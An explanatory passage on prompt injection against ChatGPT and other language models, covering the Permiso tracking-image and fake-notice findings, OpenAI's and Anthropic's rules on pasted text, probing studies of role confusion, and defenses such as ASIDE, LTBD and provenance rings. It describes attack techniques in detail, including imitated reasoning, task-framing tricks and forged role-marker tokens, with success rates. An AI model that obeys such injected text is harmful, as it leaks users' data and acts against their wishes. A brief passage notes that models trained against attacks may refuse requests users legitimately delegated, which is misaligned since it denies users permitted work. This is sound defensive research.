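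A further test loaded an image through a link shortener, and the server recorded the user's internet address, browser type and the time ChatGPT produced the answer. These records can confirm that a particular target read a particular page, which is useful for planning another attack. ChatGPT was still loading pictures from rented storage and a link shortener more than two years after the link-safety check appeared. Permiso's first report to OpenAI had "data exfiltration" in its title, but the researchers had fixed the image addresses in advance, and the requests carried no text from the conversation, so a check that looks for stolen data might have let them through.

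Permiso gives no success rate. OpenAI first replied that it could not reproduce the problem. After a more detailed report on 1 May, it marked the submission as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of someone else's earlier report. Permiso's timeline records no fix.

Lockdown Mode would probably stop the QR code and the tracking image, because it limits images in replies. Links aren't on OpenAI's list of restrictions, so the false notice would presumably still appear with a working link. If the user follows it and types in a password, ChatGPT makes no request that Lockdown Mode could block. An attacker could also use the notice to ask for the salary on the payslip, or to tell the user to turn Lockdown Mode off for this chat to see the rest of the answer.

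Criminals have already exploited people's trust in what ChatGPT displays. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* covers a campaign that Push Security disclosed on the same day as Permiso's report. The attackers published their own web page through ChatGPT's sharing feature, so it appeared at a genuine ChatGPT address. According to *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, the page claimed that heavy traffic had made the website temporarily unavailable and urged visitors to download a desktop app. The download came from a site the attackers controlled. The attackers didn't need to inject anything into the victim's session or break into OpenAI's systems.

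Permiso wants ChatGPT to separate retrieved web content more clearly from its own output. This seems feasible for links, since software can compare each address in the reply with those on the page and label any match. Sentences are harder to label because a summary usually rewords the page. Labeling the whole summary would be accurate, since all of it derives from the page, but would not warn the user about the one paragraph that the attacker dictated.

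## Whether a model can tell pasted text from its user's own words

A model can't always tell where the text in its input came from, just as a person reading a ChatGPT summary can't always tell which sentences came from a hostile web page. Chat products label each message in the context with its source, and providers train models to give some sources more authority than others. This offers some protection against hostile web pages. But when a user pastes a passage into a message, the product labels it as the user's, even if someone else wrote it.

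### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

These marks are role tags, special tokens the application places around each message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person chatting, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a web browser. The application assigns the role, so someone who writes a web page can't change the tag ChatGPT's software puts around it.

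The model still has to act on the tags, and developers train it to do so. According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train models on an explicit instruction hierarchy. In such a hierarchy, system text outranks user text, and user text outranks tool output. OpenAI's version has more levels:

| Authority | Source of the instruction |
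|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the *Model Spec* |
| System | OpenAI, through the *Model Spec* or a system message |
| Developer | The builder of the application |
| User | The person chatting |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override |
| None | Tool results, the model's earlier messages, quoted text, attachments and images |

Under these rules, ChatGPT should treat an uploaded payslip or a fetched web page as information only. The article pasted in turn 3 has the user's tag instead, which correctly identifies who sent the message but not who wrote each passage in it. OpenAI's definition of the user role allows for this, since it covers input from end users and is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

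If the model mistakes the article for the user's words, it may also ignore a request the user made. In OpenAI's order of authority, a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. If the user asked in turn 1 to keep the salary out of anything written for other people, a contrary sentence in the article would look as if the user had changed their mind.

The chat window could record which words the user pasted, but that wouldn't show whose instructions they are. Many people write a long request in another program and paste it in, and some paste a stranger's prompt, like the one in Check Point's report, because they want ChatGPT to follow it.

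### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's rule on untrusted data gives "no authority by default" to attachments, images, tool outputs and quoted text in any message. The model must treat any instructions in them as information. Text counts as quoted if it is in quotation marks, a data format such as JSON or XML, or a special block for untrusted text. OpenAI strongly advises developers to use such formatting for untrusted text, because without it, hostile instructions can be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish from the developer's own.

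Few people format a pasted email as JSON. When text has no clear boundaries, OpenAI asks the model to work out where the outside passage begins and ends, and to treat it as "implicitly quoted". The model should take particular care if the user may have missed an instruction, for example in a long message, or if following it could have irreversible effects. In these cases, it should ask before acting, if it can.

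One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the pasted article. A user pastes tips for remote work and wants an email that summarises them for colleagues. A postscript tells the model to search the user's mailbox for identity numbers and forward them to a stranger. In the answer OpenAI approves, the model drafts the summary, points out the postscript and asks whether the user wants the numbers found and forwarded. It sends nothing unless the user confirms.

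That is a sensible answer, but the model has to notice the postscript first. This is easy in the example because the request is unrelated to the task and obviously harmful. It would be harder if an article about tax contained a request to include the reader's gross salary in the summary, which would seem much more natural.

In September 2025, OpenAI clarified its treatment of implicitly quoted instructions, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes on the August 2026 revision mention no change to this rule, but they refer to a few small changes without listing them.

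Anthropic's guidance for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), defines Claude's principals as those "whose instructions Claude should give weight to" and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties in the conversation, but they are not principals. The author of a pasted email isn't one either, so a request in the email has no authority of its own, whatever tag surrounds it.

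This definition gives the right answer for the email, but Claude still has to work out who wrote each passage. Anthropic generally prefers developing good judgement in Claude to imposing strict rules. Askell and colleagues consider rules most useful where errors have very serious consequences, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Prompt injection seems to meet all three conditions, at least in a session with private data and an open outbound channel. An attacker can test a passage on the same model many times before using it on anyone.

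Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Three requests about one email

Suppose the payroll office emails the user about a wrong tax code and asks for a start date and a current address. An attacker has added a sentence asking for the last three payslips to go to an unfamiliar address, and the user overlooks it. The user pastes the whole email into ChatGPT.

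If the user adds "summarise this email", ChatGPT should describe these requests without carrying them out. It should include the one about the payslips, which the user would want to know about. The rule of treating such instructions as information works well here, provided that the model follows it.

If the user adds "do what this email asks", the same email gains authority. A flat ban on obeying pasted text would be wrong, because users may pass on their own authority, and a chatbot that refused to accept this would be useless for much ordinary work, such as filling in a form by following its printed instructions. OpenAI allows the user's unquoted words to give authority to a quotation, an attachment or a web page.

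But the user can hardly have delegated a request they never read. "Do what this email asks" reasonably covers the start date and the address, but not sending payslips to a stranger. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and ask the user to confirm.

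A delegation can also have explicit limits. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop lets customers choose the style of its chatbot's replies but not their substance. A customer's note asks the chatbot to thank people for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The chatbot should say thank you but refuse the discount.

Users sometimes delegate authority without saying so. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to follow the project's README. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that tool outputs can have this implicit authority. The model should consider how well an instruction fits the task, what harm it could do, and how much the user probably knows about the text. It can follow a low-risk instruction that the user clearly intended and ignore an unrelated one. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious effects, the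 model should ask the user. OpenAI says the model should not trust a random web page at all.

These criteria, which a careful human assistant might also use, require the model to judge what is plausible, and an attacker can write a plausible request. In an email from a payroll office, a request for payslips would attract less suspicion than a request for passwords.

OpenAI therefore warns users against very broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. *Prompt injection*, from the documentation of the AI agent project OpenClaw, lists a request to read a file and do exactly what it says as a red flag. The advice is prudent, but the user with the payroll email has a good reason to make almost the same request.

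When a user says "Do what this email asks," the model has to infer what it is allowed to do. With Hardy's capabilities, the user would instead grant permission for something specific, such as sending two facts to the payroll office, so the model wouldn't have to guess.

The user may also paste the email and write nothing else. OpenAI discusses similar cases, such as a user who pastes only an error message and wants it explained. The model should try to infer what the user wants, and if that is unclear, give a safe answer or ask. For the payroll email, ChatGPT could explain what the office wants and offer to draft a reply. It should not send anything, because the user has not asked it to act.

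Telling pasted text from the user's own words is hard for a model that has learned to obey user messages. In the payroll example, the user wrote none of the message, so every instruction in it comes from the payroll office or the attacker. The model has to recognise that a message tagged as the user's may contain no instructions from the user.

ChatGPT could ask about every uncertain case, but too many questions cause problems. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to ask more clarifying questions than a simple task requires. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions too often could get them into the habit of approving everything.

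### How Ye and colleagues measured role confusion

These rules all assume that the model keeps track of where text came from. Ye and colleagues tested this by looking inside models, in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A model might resist an injection because it recognises the text as tool output, or because the request resembles attacks it saw in training. Recognising tool output should also protect the model against new attacks, while recognising a familiar pattern may not.

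Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from its hidden state. Ordinary conversations would have been poor training material because text with a user tag usually also sounds like a user, so a probe might have learned to recognise the style rather than the tag.

The team therefore took 250 passages of web text and put each one in system, user, reasoning (a model's working notes), assistant and tool tags in turn, which produced about 1,250 sequences for each model. The words were identical under all five tags, so the probe could learn only the tags' effect on them. The researchers left out the hidden states of the tags themselves and used filler text to control for differences in position.

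For a token with hidden state h, the probe gives a probability for each role. The user score, which the paper calls "Userness", is P(user | h), and the other scores are defined the same way. The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. It changed only the tags and kept the words the same. The table gives the average reasoning score of the passages the model had written as its reasoning.

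| Tags around the conversation | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages had a reasoning score of 3% and the model's replies 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. But the reasoning passages kept their high reasoning score without tags and even inside user tags, where their user score was only 2%. The researchers had trained the probe on the effect of tags alone, yet it also responded to the style of the text. They conclude that the model represents a role's style and its tag in the same way, and that style overrides the tag when the two conflict.

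One conversation is weak evidence for that conclusion, so the team also used 200 real conversations and four models. They put the users' messages inside tool tags to approximate a web page containing a sentence that sounds like a user's request.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
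| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score dropped by only 3 to 12 percentage points when the text was in tool tags. If the models had relied on the tags, it would have dropped to nearly zero. The tags had some effect, but much less than the style.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predict what a model does. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page, and its workspace also held a file of invented credentials. Each page contained the same hidden command to send the file to an outside server. They varied the text around the command in 212 ways, some of which presented it as coming from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts.

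The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the group where the command had the lowest user scores, and in 70% of attempts in the group with the highest. The success rate rose fairly steadily in between. The researchers could calculate the score before the model produced any output.

The surrounding text might have persuaded the model for some reason unrelated to role, so Ye and colleagues compared attempts that presented the command as coming from the same role. Attempts with higher user scores still succeeded more often. Their estimate implies that a ten-percentage-point increase in user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the score itself causes the model to obey, because they changed the score only by changing the text.

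The system role also appears to depend on more than its tag. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context had a high system score even without a tag, while a genuine system message about 100 tokens later scored only about 5%. In a test of 160 prompts with conflicting system and user messages, the ratio of system to user scores helped predict which message the model would follow, with an accuracy of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

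### Which models the findings cover

Ye and colleagues also built an attack in which hostile text imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. They tested it on six OpenAI models, including three versions of GPT-5. Ordinary injections in a web page got the agent to send the file in 0 to 2% of attempts on five of the models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the imitation, the rate was 56 to 70% across all six.

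In a related test, the user's message contained a harmful request alongside text that imitated the model's reasoning. When the researchers reworded the imitation in ordinary prose but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitation had a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. A pasted article could contain the same kind of imitation. The model would then treat the passage as its own reasoning and give it more authority than the user's words, even though it was inside the user's tag.

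The team probed only the four models in the table, which have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probing requires access to a model's hidden states, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models. All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, which was by far the weakest of the six models against ordinary injections. The imitation also worked on GPT-5, which suggests a similar weakness, but the researchers did not probe GPT-5 to confirm it.

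The findings therefore don't show how today's leading models represent roles. A newer model might separate the tag from the style more reliably, or it might just have learned to recognise more attacks. Either could explain a low rate of successful attacks.

Learning to recognise attacks can also make delegation harder. If a model treats every request to upload a file as a possible attack, it will do the same when a user really wants to upload one. Ye and colleagues argue that this shifts control from the user to the model's judgement of what is allowed. When a user says "do what this email asks", the model could become safer by refusing requests that the user had every right to pass on.

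The researchers suggest that software might detect an injection by comparing a passage's tag with its probe score. This could work for a user-like command on a web page, because the text is tagged as tool output but its score indicates user text. It would not work for the same command in a pasted email, because the tag and the score would both indicate the user. Even a model that followed its tags perfectly would treat the pasted command as the user's. Training or redesigning a model to respect role tags should therefore help more with web pages and attachments than with unmarked pasted text.

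Style may sometimes help a model tell pasted text from the user's own words, because most articles don't sound like a person talking to a chatbot. But an attacker can choose the style of a hostile sentence, and one who has read the user's earlier messages, as in *ContextLure*, could probably imitate that user quite well.

Ye and colleagues also describe a risk they have not tested, that a text's tone could influence a model even if the text contains no instructions. An enthusiastic product page might make the model more enthusiastic and more likely to recommend the product. Rules about whose instructions to follow would not prevent this.

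### The Soongsil experiment on ChatGPT

In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (May 2026), Yang, Na and Choi of Soongsil University in Seoul tested the version of ChatGPT that ordinary users get. In each attempt, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained the attacker's instruction. They compared two ways of framing that instruction. The older one, which Willison described in 2022, makes the user's task look finished. The new one presents the conversation so far as an example and the attacker's task as the next thing to do.

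The older framing succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%), and the new one in 121 of 168 (72%). In both cases, ChatGPT fetched the text from a web page, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules. If ChatGPT had reliably treated the page as information, the framing should have made little difference. The result fits the view that training protects models mainly against familiar attacks. But Yang and colleagues did not examine the model's internals, and the two framings differ in ways other than familiarity.

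The test used only ChatGPT running on version 5.3 of its model, with all prompts in Korean. Between attempts, the researchers changed only a small part of the page's address, to keep ChatGPT from using a stored copy. The 72% success rate therefore applies to one attack in one situation, and the rate could be very different for other pages, languages or requests. The attacker also has to predict what the user will ask, which is easy when the user just wants a link summarised but harder when they ask about one detail on the page.

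The researchers also demonstrated a theft of personal data, using the earlier version 5.2 and an invented birthday that they assumed was in ChatGPT's memory. The first web page led ChatGPT to a second one, which contained text meant to overcome its refusal to leak personal data. ChatGPT then requested a web address that included the birthday. The server logged all three requests within five seconds. The researchers assessed this proof of concept qualitatively, so the 72% success rate does not apply to it.

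### Injection scores and pasted text

OpenAI says it trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions and to ignore injections. The two 2026 papers show how much a model's apparent resistance depends on the attack:

| Attack | Models | Location of the hostile text | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injection (Ye and colleagues) | Six OpenAI models | Web page | 0–2%, but 26% on gpt-oss-20b |
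| Imitated reasoning (Ye and colleagues) | The same six | Web page | 56–70% |
| Imitated reasoning with a harmful request (Ye and colleagues) | The same six | User's message | 17–52% on GPT-5 models, over 80% on the others |
| Older framing (Yang and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.3 | Web page | 3% |
| New framing (Yang and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.3 | Web page | 72% |

GPT-5 would have seemed almost immune if tested only with the ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. These rates may not apply to the models people use now. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's retirement from ChatGPT for February 2026 and introduced GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Han and colleagues' results for some newer models from other companies also varied widely.

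Of the tests, the one with hostile text in the user's message is most like pasted text, because the hostile text has the user's tag. But the sender in that test is an attacker who wants the harmful answer, whereas the user with the payroll email is honest and wants ChatGPT to follow their request and only read the email. The *Imprompter* attack involves an honest user who pastes a hostile prompt, but that user wants the chatbot to follow it. Samoilenko's demonstrations are closer to the payroll case because they added hostile text to an ordinary passage, but he used ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

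*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the *Model Spec*. The specification also covers honesty, personality and style, so a model could score well overall and still make many mistakes with pasted text.

A good test of pasted text would use the same email each time and vary how it reaches the model: unmarked in a message, in quotation marks, as an attachment, or through a link. The user's request should also vary. If the user asks only for a summary, the model fails if it sends the payslips the email requests. If the user asks it to follow the email's instructions, refusing to supply the start date is also a failure. If the test used only the summary request, a model could get a perfect score by never following an email's instructions.

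The *LLM Security Guidelines* for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, tell developers to assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input can control all of its output, and that "models cannot be used to sanitize data". ChatGPT's software should therefore not treat a reply or a proposed action as safe just because the model has checked the payroll email. Even a warning about the request for payslips could be incomplete, or the attacker could have written it to distract the user from something else.

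## Models built to keep instructions and data apart

An ordinary model has to infer from tags and style which text to obey, and an attacker can imitate the style. Several research teams have changed models so that the surrounding software marks each piece of text as instruction or data, and the text itself can't alter the mark. To judge these designs, the teams needed a measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart.

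### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed one. They describe a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Its output is a probability distribution over possible replies. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short request unrelated to the task. They place the probe first in the data and then in the instruction, and compare the results:

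sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins two texts, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would behave identically in both cases and score 0. A model that never treated data as instructions would answer the probe only in the second case, so its score would be high.

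Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has too many possible replies. The researchers therefore wrote probes that each have a one-word answer, called a witness, that would rarely appear by chance. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a disappointing product launch, and the probe is a question about the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe instead of treating it as part of the text.

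The practical separation score is the share of probes that a model ignores in the data, counting only the probes it answers in the instruction. Suppose a model answers eight of ten probes in the instruction and still answers two of those eight in the data. Its separation score is 6/8, or 75%. Its utility score, the share of all probes it answers in the instruction, is 8/10, or 80%. A weak model may ignore a probe in the data only because it struggles to do two things at once, so the researchers report both scores.

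The SEP test set has 9,160 cases. The researchers put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13.3% and 73.2% at keeping the two apart. The larger or newer model in a family usually scored lower than the smaller or older one. Further training raised the average score for seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. With a carefully worded prompt, GPT-4 reached 95.3% without losing utility. But it still answered hundreds of probes in the data. It also had an advantage because the researchers had used GPT-4 to write much of the test set. They suspected a real solution would need a new architecture.

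Because the probes are harmless and each test has a single turn, a high score doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker or keep instructions and data apart throughout a long session.

### ASIDE

A model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that the later layers process. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same vector in the user's request as in a stranger's article. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this first step:

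1. The application marks each stretch of text as instruction or data.
2. The model looks up the usual vector for every token.
3. For data tokens, it takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).
4. The later layers process all the vectors together, as before.

The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the relations between the data vectors, so the model can reuse what it has learned about words. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so the team trained it on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which contained an attack.

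They tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For comparison, they gave the same models the same training but ordinary vectors, with special tokens and a prompt to show which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score of every model, by 12 to 44 percentage points. It also lowered the average success rate of injections hidden in the data:

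| Test | Ordinary vectors | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, attacks in text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, attacks in program code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. When the injection came after the data, its success rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. Both models received the same rotation, so the benefit seems to depend on what a model learns to do with it.

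The loss in ordinary performance also varied. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with those of an older model, no model lost more than three percentage points. On SEP's utility measure, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 70.3% to 63.0%, and Mistral 7B, whose separation improved most, fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. The team attributes Mistral's drop to a brittle measure, since the model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

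A further experiment suggests that the rotation itself provides protection. When the researchers restored the ordinary vectors of the probes in the data, the model answered them almost twice as often. But a model can represent the difference between instructions and data and still obey instructions in the data. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer, unlike in the models Ye and colleagues studied for role confusion. The model still followed 41.3% of the injections that came after the data.

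All of these attacks came from fixed benchmarks. The team did not test against an attacker who knew about the rotation and searched for text that would overcome it.

### LTBD

Using ASIDE means retraining the whole model. In *LTBD* (October 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues presented a method that trains only the vectors of four tokens added to the model's vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. These tokens mark the beginning and end of the instruction and the beginning and end of the data.

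The researchers first recorded the model's answer to a normal task. They then added an injection to the data and recorded the undefended model's answer. Finally, they adjusted the four vectors so that the model would give the normal answer rather than the hijacked one, even when the injection was present.

They tested four models. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the undefended model, then the figure for the same model with LTBD. The win rate is the share of replies that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

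| Model | Attack success, AlpacaFarm | Attack success, SEP | Attack success, CyberSecEval2 | Win rate, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% → 0% | 74.5% → 2.0% | 45.5% → 7.3% | 33.8% → 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% → 0% | 75.0% → 2.0% | 38.2% → 7.3% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 89.9% → 0% | 78.5% → 1.6% | 34.6% → 1.8% | 36.0% → 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8% → 0% | 86.6% → 1.9% | 50.9% → 12.7% | 37.7% → 41.7% |

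Ordinary performance mostly held up. The largest loss was on SEP's tasks, where Llama 3.1's win rate fell from 59.0% to 54.9%.

The position of the tokens matters a great deal. With a simpler form of the training, Llama 3.1 followed 33.8% of the SEP injections when all four tokens were at the start of the prompt, and 3.4% when they were placed around the instruction and the data.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models against attackers who knew the design and wrote imitation markers in five patterns, for example to end the data early and open a false instruction. At most 0.48% of the attacks succeeded on any model, which is probably a single case. However, the training had included the same five patterns, so the test gives little evidence about other forgeries. The team reports no automatic search for hostile text like the one used in *Imprompter*.

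### The same characters with different authority

A forged role marker can look identical to a real one in the logs but reach the model as different tokens. A program called a tokenizer turns characters into tokens before the model reads them. It normally turns a role marker into one reserved token, but it can also encode the same characters as several ordinary tokens.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (September 2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They put a forged system message into a tool's output and encoded its markers both ways. To make the comparison fair, they split some ordinary text in the first version so that both versions had the same number of tokens. An attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool. The table shows results for 400 cases in which that tool would do direct harm.

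| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Markers as ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% |

This is probably because reserved markers appear during training only where a new turn really begins. Qwen3-8B is less sensitive because it can detect the forged turn from its wording when it reasons before acting. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, the gap grew from 8 to 50 percentage points.

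The marker's authority comes from its vector, so another token with a similar vector can have the same effect. When the researchers replaced each reserved marker's vector in Llama 3.1 with that of the nearest ordinary token, 98.4% of the attacks succeeded. An attacker can therefore look for ordinary tokens with vectors similar to the markers'. With the reserved tokens blocked, the best spelling that Zhan and colleagues found succeeded in 92.2% of cases on Llama 3.1, compared with 98.0% without the defence.

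Developers who run open models can therefore reduce the risk by encoding outside text as ordinary tokens, but they can't rely on it. The standard setting for this also misses some markers. Zhan and colleagues found that it leaves the markers around tool output intact in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. They did not test hosted services such as ChatGPT, where the provider controls the tokenizer.

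LTBD's markers could have a similar weakness. Their vectors start from random values, so they may be far from the vector of any ordinary token, but Zhao and colleagues don't report searching for near matches.

### Carrying origin through the network

ASIDE marks data only at the first layer. The provenance-aware transformer, which Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, presented in September 2026, uses the origin of each token in every layer. The application assigns each token to one of four "rings":

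- Ring 0 holds the operator's instructions.
- Ring 1 holds the model's own earlier output.
- Ring 2 holds the user's input and other permitted content.
- Ring 3 holds untrusted content from outside.

The model adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's usual vector. It also changes attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier tokens. For a token i and an earlier token j, the attention score is

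a(i, j) = (q_i · k_j)/√d + B(r_i, r_j)

In the first term, which is the same as in an ordinary model, q_i and k_j are vectors computed from the two tokens, and d is the length of each vector. The second term depends only on which rings the two tokens are in. It starts at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number when a token in Ring 1 or 2 draws on one in Ring 3. When the model turns these scores into shares, a large negative score gives a share close to zero, so its replies take almost nothing from Ring 3.

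The team trained four models, first on 105,000 general examples and then on 60,200 examples designed to teach them to ignore Ring 3. They tested the models on SEP and three sets of unfamiliar tasks. In the last column, 50% means a judge found the new model as good as the original.

| Model | Attack success, SEP | Highest attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
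| SmolLM2 360M | 40.2% → 0.5% | 84.5% → 0.05% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% → 0.7% | 24.1% → 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1% → 0.6% | 84.5% → 0% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% → 0.7% | 51.7% → 0.03% | 42.7% |

Mistral became noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, but its performance dropped further when it was trained without the new components, to a win rate of 28.0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested informed attackers more thoroughly than the other two teams. They gave two automatic search methods full access to the weights of the defended Llama model. One succeeded in 1.4% of cases, compared with 50.7% on the undefended model, and the other in 1.6%, compared with 48.4%. Most of the protection comes from the attention term. When the researchers set it to zero in the trained Llama model, 72.0% of the SEP attacks succeeded, more than twice the rate before the change.

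The near-zero rates show that the model can ignore a hostile passage that the software has already singled out, but a chatbot's software could rarely single one out. In the attack examples used for training, the researchers put only the injected sentence in Ring 3 and left the document around it in Ring 2. The SEP test examples are built the same way. When a chatbot fetches an article, nothing marks the hostile sentence. If the software puts the whole article in Ring 3, the model will ignore the text that the user wants summarised. If it puts the article in Ring 2, the hostile sentence has the same standing as the user's own words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses useful content along with attacks, and suggest finer divisions.

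ASIDE and LTBD have a harder task because they mark all of the data, which the model still has to use. This may partly explain ASIDE's higher attack rates.

### Whether perfect separation is possible

In most models, instructions and data share the same embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar argued in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026) that training alone can never guarantee protection against attacks, even if attack rates are low.

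The argument concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. Pant and colleagues allow these to depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how its author has encoded it. A model should make the same decision about a request in plain English as about the same request in a scrambled encoding. They rely on three premises:

1. Untrusted text enters the computation that produces these decisions.
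2. The model can work out where a text came from only by using representations that trusted and untrusted text share.
3. One meaning has a practically endless number of encodings. Training covers only some of them, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the rest alike.

For the second premise, they use a standard result from statistics. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is ½(1 − TV). TV measures the difference between the two distributions of representations, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, so any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee correct decisions for every input.

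A model may still correctly handle encodings that its training didn't cover, so these gaps don't imply that every model has a successful attack against it. When Pant and colleagues tried five attacks on two models, both refused every time, although the attacks changed the length and wording of their replies.

A word such as "you" starts with the same vector in an instruction and in an article. Later layers add context that could separate the two, but Pant and colleagues' argument assumes that some overlap remains. Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it. Their definition of a correct decision is also an incomplete test of security, because a model that obeyed every injected command in every encoding would satisfy it.

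Pant and colleagues say that their argument doesn't apply to ASIDE, because ASIDE gives data tokens their own vectors from the first layer. The second premise therefore doesn't hold, at least at the start of the network. But untrusted text still affects the model's decisions, and the model still has to learn how to treat rotated text from a limited number of examples. Although the argument doesn't rule out a guarantee for ASIDE, the design's attack rates show that it doesn't provide one.

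The argument still applies to LTBD, because the text between its markers keeps the shared vectors and the model has to learn to follow the markers. The provenance-aware transformer supplies the text's origin directly, which removes the argument's second premise, and its attention term weakens the first. The argument would not apply at all if the block on Ring 3 were absolute, but the actual block is a finite number that training can change. An absolute block would also prevent the model from summarising a Ring 3 article.

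Low attack success rates are still useful, but how useful depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed. Pant and colleagues compare the problem to buffer overflows, an older class of flaw in which a computer runs data as program code. Engineers needed about three decades of layered defences to contain buffer overflows. For language models, Pant and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect defences and limiting the damage a compromised model can do. Their argument is also compatible with having software outside the model decide on tool use and memory.

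### What the input box would have to record

All three designs need the application to mark which text is instructions and which is data. Zverev and colleagues describe ASIDE in an email client, where the user's typed request is the instruction and every email is data. They leave general chatbots out of scope. Zhang and colleagues put everything the user enters in Ring 2. In the example session, the pasted article would therefore be part of the user's request, and a model with any of these designs could treat it as an instruction.

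Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list provenance labels among the defences against attackers who control outside content. For a chatbot, the labels would have to start in the input box. The software could record how each stretch of text arrived, keep that record while the user edits the message, and pass a mark to the model with every token. None of the three teams built such an interface, but a reasonable set of starting rules might look like this:

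| How the text arrived | What the software can record | Starting mark |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | The typing | Instruction |
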